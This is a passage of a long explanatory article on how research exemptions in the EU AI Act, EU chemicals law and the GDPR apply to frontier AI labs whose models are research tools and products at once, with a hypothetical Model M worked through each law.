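# Research exemptions and frontier AI labs whose research is also their product

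## What research exemptions are, and why frontier labs strain them

A research exemption is a rule that removes or lightens a duty that would otherwise apply to research. Many fields have such rules. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a scientist can experiment with small amounts of some dangerous substances that a manufacturer could use only with official authorisation. European copyright law lets universities copy books and articles in bulk for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. American export rules let a physicist explain new results to a foreign colleague if the physicist intends to publish them and has accepted no restrictions on doing so. Research sometimes faces stricter rules than other work. A psychologist at an American university often needs a committee's approval before showing volunteers two versions of a message, while an advertising agency usually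 needs no such approval to run the same comparison on customers.

All these rules assume that someone can tell research from commerce. Industrial labs have always blurred that line a little, because companies fund their research in the hope of selling something. But in the drug industry, for example, the compound in the lab and the drug on sale were separate objects, usually years apart, so a regulator could deal with them one at a time. That gap is much shorter at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same model can be a research result, a tool for further research and a product.

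### Why research gets separate treatment

The oldest reason for research exemptions is freedom of inquiry. A government that can forbid an experiment can also stop people from learning its result, so the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". Nobody reads this literally, since a virologist may not infect people without their consent, but it means that whoever wants to add a rule must justify it.

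A more practical reason for exempting research is that it is usually small and closely watched. REACH defines scientific research and development as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. If a flask breaks, the harm stays in the room, and the people there know what was in it. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, borrowed from REACH in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) to work out what "scientific research" might mean in AI law. It drew on two features of the REACH definition, laboratory scale under controlled conditions and an aim other than developing a product. Apollo Research also allowed that the European Commission might accept science on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, so small size is at most a typical feature of research.

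Another reason for research exemptions is public benefit. A mathematician who publishes a theorem receives only a small fraction of its value to everyone else. Costs that a business would pass on to its customers can therefore stop such research, and the public loses more than the mathematician when that happens.

These reasons do not all apply equally well to a frontier lab. Its scientists have as good a claim to free inquiry as anyone, but they work at enormous scale, and how much the public learns from their work depends on what the company chooses to publish.

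### The five tests

Officials could not apply a statute that exempted anything beneficial and small enough to be safe. Legislators instead rely on observable signs of these qualities, five of which are common.

- Who does the work: EU copyright law reserves its broadest permission for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text or other data, for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.
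- What the work is for: the EU AI Act leaves out systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.
- What stage the work has reached: the same Act leaves out research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone markets it or puts it into service.
- Whether the researchers publish: US export rules have a fundamental research exclusion, which leaves uncontrolled the results of research that scientists mean to publish and have accepted no restrictions on.
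- Who pays: the Common Rule, the US federal regulation protecting people who take part in research, covers studies that federal agencies fund or conduct.

In a university chemistry department, the five signs mostly agree. The researchers are academics, they want to understand something, any product is a long way off, they publish their work, and public grants provide most of their funding. An official who checked only one sign would seldom be wrong, which is probably why so many rules use only one.

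### Research and product in the same model

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to learn from users' feedback. About two months later it announced a paid subscription. In January 2025 it also launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, as a research preview, at first only for American customers on its $200-a-month plan. The next month Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, "in research preview", according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models. Companies may use the phrase sincerely, since they do learn a lot from early users. But it does little to distinguish research from commerce when the paying customers are also the source of the research data.

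Labs also use their products in research. Before Claude Code came out, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80% of it. Some of that code trains new models, and some keeps the business running. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the programming interface that connects customers' software to Anthropic's models.

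OpenAI's staff rely just as heavily on their own product. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI sells, by counting output tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens for OpenAI's employees, 63% for organisations and 16.5% for individual users. OpenAI presented its own figure as a sign of how customers might behave once cost, access and training no longer limit them, so its employees' working habits also serve as market research. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* found that by June 2026 the heaviest users inside the company regularly started more than 60 hours of Codex work in a single day by running many agents in parallel.

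Employees often have access to a model well before customers do. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in March 2023, so staff already had it when ChatGPT was first released to the public. A developer's use of its own model inside the company, before release or instead of it, is usually called internal deployment. Whether EU law covers it is an open question.

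It would be even harder to name the day when Claude Opus 4.6 moved from development into use. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of the model for provisional use during late-stage training, and more of them began using it over time. Internal use also doesn't have to be research. Pistillo points out that a company's legal or HR department can use an unreleased model too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described much of AI research as a labour-intensive process whose goal is to get an improvement into one of the company's core models. OpenAI's products are built on those models, so this comes close to describing product-oriented research, meaning research aimed at making or improving a product. The company also gave other aims, including learning how to keep advanced AI under human control, and one project can easily serve both that aim and product improvement.

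In that report, OpenAI counted as a "researcher" any member of its research organisation, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. It sorted their work using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scheme puts "serving" (running finished models to answer requests) in the same phase as training runs. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in the research organisation.

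OpenAI's second *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured how well those agents perform. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. Performance varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. These tasks were counted as research, although inference code, which runs a trained model, is also used to serve customers.

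The interviews behind the November report matter more here than the percentages because they describe a product on sale contributing ideas to the next product. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they had sampled from the making of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic has a comparable figure, though it measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index should be treated with caution because it relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

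If a lab kept separate chips for research and for customers, an auditor could measure how much of its computing power went to each. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three things the company now reports, on the grounds that the public cannot otherwise see what happens inside. Any such figure would probably need frequent updating, because a lab can reassign its hardware quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary signs that it might have critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. These figures cover only training and experimentation, so they don't show the customers' share.

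Publication doesn't separate research from product development any better. Frontier labs publish a lot but withhold what would help a rival. When OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model can compress text, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs "rarely share this kind of data", although researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

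A harder case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its broad conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. A university scientist would also have published the evidence that METR had found most informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, with cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

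### What still looks like ordinary research

Frontier labs still do some research that is separate from product development. They have research teams, write papers, and run many small experiments that nobody will ever sell. Apollo Research lists some that would probably count as scientific research on a narrow reading. They include "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, models built to learn how neural networks work inside, and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies.

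OpenAI says people also remain in charge of the research. They set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Some of the output is also traditional science. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results, many with formal versions of the proofs, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

The overlap between a lab's research and product activities seems to be a matter of degree. A sensible official could classify most of them, counting a fruit-fly simulation as research and a sales call as commercial, whatever company they happen in. But many of the rules apply to a model or the data that went into it, and research and product work share the large general-purpose model. OpenAI's mathematics work, for example, came from an internal model.

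An experiment at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to separate research from product use. To measure its models' research judgement, the company took 129 moments from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions at which the person had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, had the better suggestion 64% of the time, though Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the result is not a general comparison of models and people. The sessions were research, use of a product, and data for evaluating the next product all at once, so a rule that depends on which of these they were will catch or miss them more or less by accident.

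### Model M

The problem is easier to follow with a single case. Model M and the frontier lab that makes it are invented, but each step in the model's history resembles something real labs do.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The lab trains Model M on copied books and on users' chats with its earlier products. |
| March | The lab's researchers, some of them foreign nationals, begin using Model M to write training code. |
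| May | The lab tests two versions of Model M on 1% of its users. |
| June | The lab publishes a paper about Model M but keeps its weights private. |
| July | The lab starts selling access to Model M. |
| September | A university safety group studies Model M. |

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The lab shares a description of Model M but keeps the weights to itself.

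A company does all the work from January to August, but the purpose of that work is harder to classify. The researchers who use Model M in March are doing research in the everyday sense, and they hope it will produce a better model to sell. The May comparison is set up as a controlled experiment, but its most likely result is a decision about which version to ship. The stage of the work depends on whether the model counts as in use from March, when employees begin to rely on it, or from July, when customers do. The June paper counts as publication for readers who want to know how Model M performs, but hardly at all for those who want to rebuild it. Investors and customers fund everything until September, when the university group may well bring a public grant.

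The September study comes closest to the chemistry department's work, because academics are carrying it out to understand something and intend to publish. But the product they are studying has already been on sale for two months.

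## Exemption before release: the EU AI Act

EU product law imposes few duties on manufacturers until they supply a product. The AI Act follows the same pattern and largely exempts research before that point. Where the point lies matters a great deal to frontier labs, because supply brings substantial duties. Since August 2025, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to document how it built the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General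 FAQ* on these rules gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission would enforce them with fines.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model with other parts added, such as a chat window or access to files. A coding agent that runs on Model M, for example, is a system.

### Research with a model and research on a model

Article 2 of the Act, which AI Act Explorer's *Article 2* reproduces with its latest amendments, contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, and whatever they produce, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically" built them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

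A fruit-fly simulation used only for science would stay exempt under Article 2(6) no matter how long biologists used it. Training a commercial chatbot is exempt under Article 2(8), but only until the chatbot is released.

The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption in Article 2(6) narrow. It doesn't cover a model that a lab trains partly to study and partly to sell. According to Recital 25 (text in AI Act Explorer), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, systems outside the exemption remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research. ChatGPT therefore doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it to plan experiments. A specialised research agent built around a general-purpose model is a harder case. Pistillo points out that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so the agent might be exempt even if the model inside it is not. Another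 chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

Article 2(8) is more useful to a frontier lab because it requires no scientific purpose, and Recital 25 expressly applies it to product-oriented research. However, other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies during development, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It's also unclear which activities qualify. Pistillo divides model development into experiments and planning, pretraining, and the post-training that improves the raw model, and concludes that the exemption might cover all of it or only part of it.

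Some duties still apply during development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the two weeks can run out before training ends. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from early 2025, also noted that a developer's documentation must cover training and testing, and that its risk assessment must include risks arising from development. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects developers to start talking to it early. But the Commission tied these early duties to models that companies intend to place on the market. A lab that never intended to release a model would have a better argument for not reporting it to the Commission.

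The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) effectively contains another exemption. It covers models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, except those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The exception doesn't include the word "scientific", so a lab doing product-oriented research could rely on it even where it couldn't rely on Article 2(6).

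The exemption in Recital 109 looks even broader. As quoted in AI Act Explorer's *Recital 109*, it exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. Read literally, this would cover anyone who uses a model for scientific research, even if its maker built it for another purpose. Pistillo rejects that reading because Article 2(6) requires both development and use to be scientific, and under EU case law a recital cannot override an article.

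### Whether internal use counts

None of these provisions mentions internal deployment. California's SB 53, by contrast, refers expressly to a developer's internal use of its models. Pistillo set out the case that the EU Act often covers it too in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The main argument has four steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union. A company can therefore put a system into service without having a single customer for it.
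2. A model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to tools, data and an interface. Doing so makes it part of a system.
3. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore begin when the company gives the system to its own staff.

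The first step relies on the plain wording of the Act. The second is a fact about how labs work, and examples are easy to find. Google DeepMind built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve on its Gemini models and used it to make its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of those same models. Nearly all the legal difficulty is in the third step, because it depends on a recital.

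Pistillo also considers a shorter argument but finds it less persuasive than the four-step one. The Act defines placing on the market as a first supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU regulation on deforestation uses a similar phrase to include goods for a trader's own business. If the AI Act works the same way, a lab places a model on the market as soon as its own staff use it for business. But few people would say that a tool used only inside a company is on the market, and this reading would leave little difference between two terms that the legislators defined separately.

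Two other parts of Article 2 cover anyone in the EU who uses a system professionally, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. If a Californian lab ran an unreleased research agent in California and sent the results to its staff in Dublin, the agent would arguably fall under the Act, even if nobody in Ireland had ever logged into it. But both provisions concern only systems, and the Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement. An internal coding agent would probably face few of them. The duties that would change a lab's behaviour are those on general-purpose models, and Pistillo needs the third step for those.

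An argument from purpose supports it. If the Act covered internal systems in general but exempted those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker technology but not the stronger. Pistillo concedes a possible answer, that legislators chose lighter rules for general-purpose models throughout the Act and may have accepted this result too.

### Objections from the text

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Legislators presumably made this distinction deliberately, since they used both phrases in the same sentence. Pistillo speculates that they saw no need to mention putting a model into service because Recital 97 already treated doing so as placing it on the market.

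A lab could find a better objection in Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research and development from the definition of a general-purpose AI model until they are placed on the market. The lab could argue that its researchers' use of an unreleased model to write training code falls within this exclusion. Pistillo's argument implies that the exclusion no longer applies, because the lab has already built the model into a working system, which counts as placing it on the market under Recital 97. But this is close to circular, since the rule in Recital 97 applies to general-purpose models, and a model in research use doesn't become one until somebody places it on the market. A judge could reach opposite results depending on which provision they started from.

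The lab has a small advantage because recitals, unlike articles, are not binding. Pistillo relies on EU case law under which a recital may clarify an article, which is consistent with rejecting Recital 109 for contradicting an article. The disagreement is over whether Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or broadens it. The lab's position seems fairly strong while only researchers use the model, and much weaker once the legal department uses it to draft contracts, because that is neither research nor prototyping.

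Recital 97 also contains an exception for some internal uses. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and that nobody's rights are affected. Labs would have trouble meeting the first condition for much of their internal deployment, because a company whose models write most of its code can hardly call them inessential to its products. It might reply that last year's model could have done the same job.

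The next sentence of the recital is a more serious problem for labs. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission, in its early answers, read this sentence together with the previous one and treated the absence of systemic risk as a further condition of the internal-use exception. A frontier lab's newest model will almost always be above the 10^25 threshold, so on this reading the exception is of no use for the models that matter most. The sentence after that excludes from the definition any model used solely for research, development and prototyping before it is placed on the market. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, take this to be a research exception for systemic-risk models too, so the two sentences support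 opposite conclusions about the same unreleased model.

The European Commission's later position, the closest there is to an official view on internal deployment, partly supports Pistillo's conclusion. In its FAQ, the Commission counted a model as placed on the market, and therefore covered by the Act, if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission added that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

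"Own use" has to be use in the Union, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the courts will read that phrase. A Californian lab that kept an unreleased model and its output from its European staff could make a fairly strong argument that the Act did not apply to the model before release. Doing so might disrupt the lab very little if most of its researchers work outside Europe.

### The comparison with chemicals

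If the Act does cover internal use, a lab could still try to rely on Article 2(6). Whether that works would depend on the meaning of "scientific", which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo uses REACH to interpret the word, as Apollo Research did, and compares both scale and purpose.

REACH sets a one-tonne limit on scientific research. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency defines "controlled conditions" as measures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified people handle the substance and collecting the waste. The agency gives laboratory experiments and routine quality control as examples of scientific research. The other category, "product and process orientated" research, is scientific work connected with developing a product or further developing a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant and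 investigating new applications for a substance.

Some AI research fits this scheme well. OpenAI trained models with an architecture much like that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and forced most of their weights to zero to make their internal computations easier to separate. The models were small, used an outdated architecture, and were not meant for sale. Product-oriented research, according to Pistillo, includes better use of graphics chips and training methods that patch weaknesses in current systems. Whether research on a model's internal workings deserves an exemption is a separate question, which also arises for safety research inside the labs.

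The comparison is weaker because AI has no good equivalent of the tonne. Weight is a reasonable measure for chemicals because the amount of a substance limits how many people it can reach. The obvious substitute is the computing power used in training, which the Act already uses to identify systemic risk. But computing power is a poor guide to how far a model can spread or what its users will do with it. Someone can copy a model's files in minutes, and a small experiment may produce a training technique that the lab applies to its largest model the following week.

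Very large projects can also be scientific research, as the Large Hadron Collider plainly is, so size is not a reliable test. EU data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale.

Purpose alone can't determine which research is exempt either. Pistillo imagines an AI system that devises and tests a new way for neural networks to learn, which the system's developer then uses as the basis for its next generation of models. At the time of the experiment, it might have been impossible to tell whether the work was scientific or product-oriented. Chemists occasionally face the same uncertainty, but frontier labs face it in much of their research because almost any general finding about how models learn could improve the next model.

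"Controlled conditions" probably carries over best. An inspector could check who has access to an experimental model, which machines it can reach and what happens to its output. A deliberately flawed model on an isolated computer would pass, but an agent that can change the company's main codebase would not. However, this would test how well the lab had contained the model, not whether the research was scientific. Courts don't have to borrow definitions from chemicals law, and Pistillo offers REACH only as "an initial point of reference".

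### Academics who publish and companies that don't

Legal scholars agree that the research exemptions are unclear. Michèle Finck called the exemption for science precarious in a 2025 article, and joined others in asking the EU to either revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. Critics disagree about who suffers from the confusion.

Wernick and Meding think academics can lose the exemption by following the normal practice of their field. Article 2(6) protects a scientist who puts a model into service, for example by using it in the laboratory or handing it directly to a collaborator, but it doesn't mention placing a model on the market. Machine-learning researchers routinely upload their models to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and the leading conferences encourage them to. A free download can still be a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", because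 the Act expressly includes supply free of charge.

One defence is that a release isn't "commercial". The Commission's general guide to product law treats commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, which officials judge case by case from factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions. Although this would seem to protect a doctoral student who uploads one model, Wernick and Meding doubt that it does. They expect a broad reading of "commercial" that could include universities, because the Act counts public authorities among the possible providers of AI and many high-risk uses are in public administration. The exemption for open-source software helps only in part, since it doesn't cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk.

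Their reading of the text is good, but the number of researchers at risk may be small. The Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, which is beyond most university budgets. Someone who adapts an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The danger is greater for a researcher who puts a working demonstration online in a high-risk area, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Wernick and Meding accept that research organisations are an unlikely target for enforcement. They worry that a university lawyer who reads about fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules will advise against publishing.

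Their suggestions for avoiding trouble include publishing a model's weights without an interface, because the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems. This may be legally sound, but it's a strange outcome for a safety law, since weights are the part other people can most freely alter.

The opposite complaint is that companies could exploit the exemption. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar, warned in 2023 that it could invite regulatory arbitrage because it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research and development. She also thought it unfair for an organisation to claim the exemption and keep its results secret, given the EU's support for open science. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) develops the concern about arbitrage using the term "avoision", for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, a tactic must comply with the letter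 of the law, defeat its intent and make economic sense.

Yew and colleagues describe several ways a company might exploit the research exemption. It could present work aimed at the market as research and publish nothing useful. It could use the promise of open-ended research to keep talented people from joining rivals, use patents to keep others out of a field, and give up the exemption once it was ready to sell. Or it could run exempt research alongside a commercial team without looking closely at the data or models that passed from one to the other. As a precedent, they cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules.

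They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of companies doing any of this under the AI Act. A frontier lab would have more reason to avoid the delay and disclosure that come with compliance than the expense. Estimates they cite put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which would hurt a start-up, but the Commission's own figure for training a model at the systemic-risk threshold is tens of millions of euros. No lab could plausibly claim that its flagship model exists solely for science, so Article 2(6) would be of little use for avoiding these obligations. Article 2(8) would work much better, because the lab only has to keep describing a model as under development while its staff use it every day. This is why the dispute over internal deployment matters so much for this complaint.

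The two complaints have the same cause. The exemptions apply to what happens before release, so an academic who shares a model is more exposed than a company that keeps one private. Making publication a condition of the exemption would answer Colonna's objection but leave academics worse off, unless the EU also made clear that publishing a model for research doesn't place it on the market. Wernick and Meding ask the Commission to settle when academic publication triggers the Act, and say that any relief for academics should not let companies escape their duties.

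### Guidance and amendments

In its early answers, the Commission promised more detail on how the duties apply during development. But the law firm Orrick found no significant explanation of this in the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models (*EU Commission*, 2025).

Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an EU portal, reported in January that stakeholders had asked the Commission for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Those cases are very different from a lab whose unreleased model helps to train the next one. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026, and none of them are on the research exemptions.

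The EU has also amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The package changed other parts of Article 2, but the side-by-side text in AI Act Explorer shows no change to Article 2(6) or 2(8). It gave academics with high-risk demonstrations more time. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for areas such as employment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

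The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more relevant to the labs' situation. Signatories must describe how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These provisions were evidently written with internal research in mind, but the Code can't determine whether the Act applies to a model that has never left the company.

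### Model M under the Act

Suppose that Model M's developer is a Californian lab with an office in Dublin and customers across Europe, and that training took more than 10^25 operations. The lab plans to sell Model M in the EU, so it had to notify the Commission by around January, even though Article 2(8) exempted the training.

In March the lab's researchers start using Model M to write training code. Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the model, because the lab built it to sell. Article 2(8) still covers work to improve Model M, but the researchers are now also using the model for other work. If the Dublin staff have access, Model M is on the EU market from that moment under Pistillo's argument. The lab would then have to publish a summary of the model's training data four months before the product launch, and might have to reveal that the model exists. Its best reply is Article 3(63), since the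 staff have so far used Model M only for research and development. If the lab had kept the model in California, it could also make the territorial argument.

The May test probably puts Model M on the EU market. The lab gives two versions of the model to 1% of its users, some of whom are probably in the EU. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply there and sets no minimum number of users. Calling the comparison an experiment doesn't exempt it, because Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The two versions probably count as one model, since the European Commission doesn't treat different stages of a model's development as different models. A lab could keep its model off the EU market by running the test only on users outside the EU.

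The June paper barely changes the lab's position under the Act. Publishing it triggers no duty, because describing a model isn't supplying it, and the lab gains nothing under either exemption by sharing its results. If the lab had also released the weights, that would have placed Model M on the market, unless the May test had already done so. An open-source licence wouldn't have exempted the lab from the duties, because the model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

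Once sales begin in July, the Act clearly applies. The lab's researchers keep using Model M, but under Recital 25 their research doesn't remove it from the Act's scope. The successor they are training with Model M is still in development and exempt under Article 2(8), at least until the lab's staff start using the successor too.

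## Exemption for scientific purposes: personal data

The AI Act's exemption for development doesn't suspend data protection law. Model M's lab has users in Europe, so from January, six months before it sells access to the model, it owes duties to the people in its training data. Most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on nearly any use of information about an identifiable person. The GDPR has no general exemption for research, but it relaxes particular duties when an organisation uses personal data for "scientific research purposes". This depends on the purpose of each use, so a lab can owe its users different duties for different uses of the same chats.

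### What a research purpose changes

An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose normally has to check that any new purpose is compatible with it, for instance by asking how closely the two are related and how the change could affect people. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* in April 2026. In one example, a private institute collects social media posts to study a dialect and later uses them to develop a spelling app for another research project. The institute can skip the compatibility check.

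The institute still needs a legal basis. In the example it relies on "legitimate interest", which requires an organisation to weigh its reasons for using the data against the interests of the people concerned. A research purpose also helps here, because the board gives genuine research significant weight in that balance. It helps less if the organisation originally relied on consent, since research beyond what people agreed to may need fresh consent or another legal basis.

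The presumption does not apply in reverse, so an organisation that collects data for research has to run the compatibility check before using them for another purpose.

Organisations can also store research data longer than other data, but only if they will use the data "solely" for research or a few similar purposes, such as archiving. A lab that kept old chats both to study bias and to train products could not rely on this rule. The EDPB also does not accept research in general as a reason to keep data, so a lab would have to name at least an area of research and explain how it expected to use the chats there.

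The GDPR limits three of people's rights as well:

- **Information.** An organisation that obtained data from somewhere else doesn't have to inform each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. This exception doesn't cover data that people supplied themselves, so a lab must still tell its users. It might help with the colleagues and relatives whom users discuss in their chats.
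- **Erasure.** An organisation can refuse to delete data if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary of the guidelines, gives the example of a developer who wants an old first name removed from the records of an open-source project. An institute studying the project's history can refuse.
- **Objection.** An organisation can reject an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

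The board wants authorities to interpret the limits on the rights to erasure and objection narrowly. A lab with a million chats would struggle to show that losing one person's chats would seriously impair a study.

The exemption depends on safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data where they can, or replace names and other identifiers with codes. They may also need independent ethical review or a secure computing environment. Identifiers are hard to remove from chats because people type names, employers and illnesses into them. Health data and other sensitive categories need a justification beyond the research purpose, such as explicit consent or a specific law.

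The same presumption of compatibility applies when one organisation gives data to another for research. The best-known dispute over such a transfer to an AI company predates the GDPR. It concerned patient records that London's Royal Free hospital gave to DeepMind.

### Six signs of genuine research

The GDPR's articles don't define scientific research. Recital 159 asks for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts this but adds that the term "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". Its draft lists six factors:

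1. **Method.** The researchers work systematically, usually with a hypothesis and a research plan.
2. **Ethics.** They follow the ethical standards of their field, which cover matters such as consent to take part, accountability and oversight.
3. **Verifiability and transparency.** Other people can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The researchers share their results, within legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
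4. **Autonomy and independence.** Qualified researchers choose their questions and methods without undue pressure, and are free to publish.
5. **Objective.** The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing.
6. **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

An organisation that meets all six factors can presume that its work is scientific research. If it does not meet them all, it has to justify the label, and each factor it meets strengthens its case.

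Research with commercial aims can still count as scientific research. The board's first example is a drug company's clinical trial, and its second is an AI start-up's study of bias in generative models. The start-up applies for money from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. It forms a joint group with a university faculty, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as scientific research in the board's example, even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

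A retailer that studies its online customers' purchases and visits to plan its marketing fails the test. Its marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees or reviews the results, and the company's only aim is commercial.

The start-up gets its ethical review from the university and its duty to publish from the foundation, whereas a frontier lab can pay for a study itself and staff it with its own scientists. The draft doesn't require outside partners, but a lab without them would have to find other evidence of independence.

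The board adopted this version of the guidelines for public consultation, so the factors may change in the final text. The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*.

### One set of chats, two uses

Frontier labs already train on consumers' chats and generally tell them so. In August 2025 Anthropic announced terms that let people on its consumer plans choose whether it may train on their new or resumed chats. If they agree, Anthropic keeps those chats for up to five years. Otherwise it normally keeps them for 30 days. At that time, OpenAI's settings let it train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default.

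A lab that names training as a purpose from the start doesn't need to presume that training is compatible with an earlier purpose. Research status would help more if a lab wanted to train on chats it had collected before changing its terms.

Suppose Model M's lab has such a collection of chats from an earlier assistant. One team wants to use the chats to train the next model. Another wants to find out whether the assistant gave worse career advice to people with foreign-sounding names, and to publish the results.

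| Factor | Training the next model | Publishing the bias study |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Probably met, since the team compares training runs systematically | Met if the team follows a research plan |
| Ethics | Doubtful unless someone reviews the use of the chats | Met if the team obtains a review |
| Verifiability | Mostly missing, since outsiders can't check the data or methods | Met if readers can check the findings |
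| Independence | Doubtful, since the company sets the goal | Depends on whether the company could block the paper |
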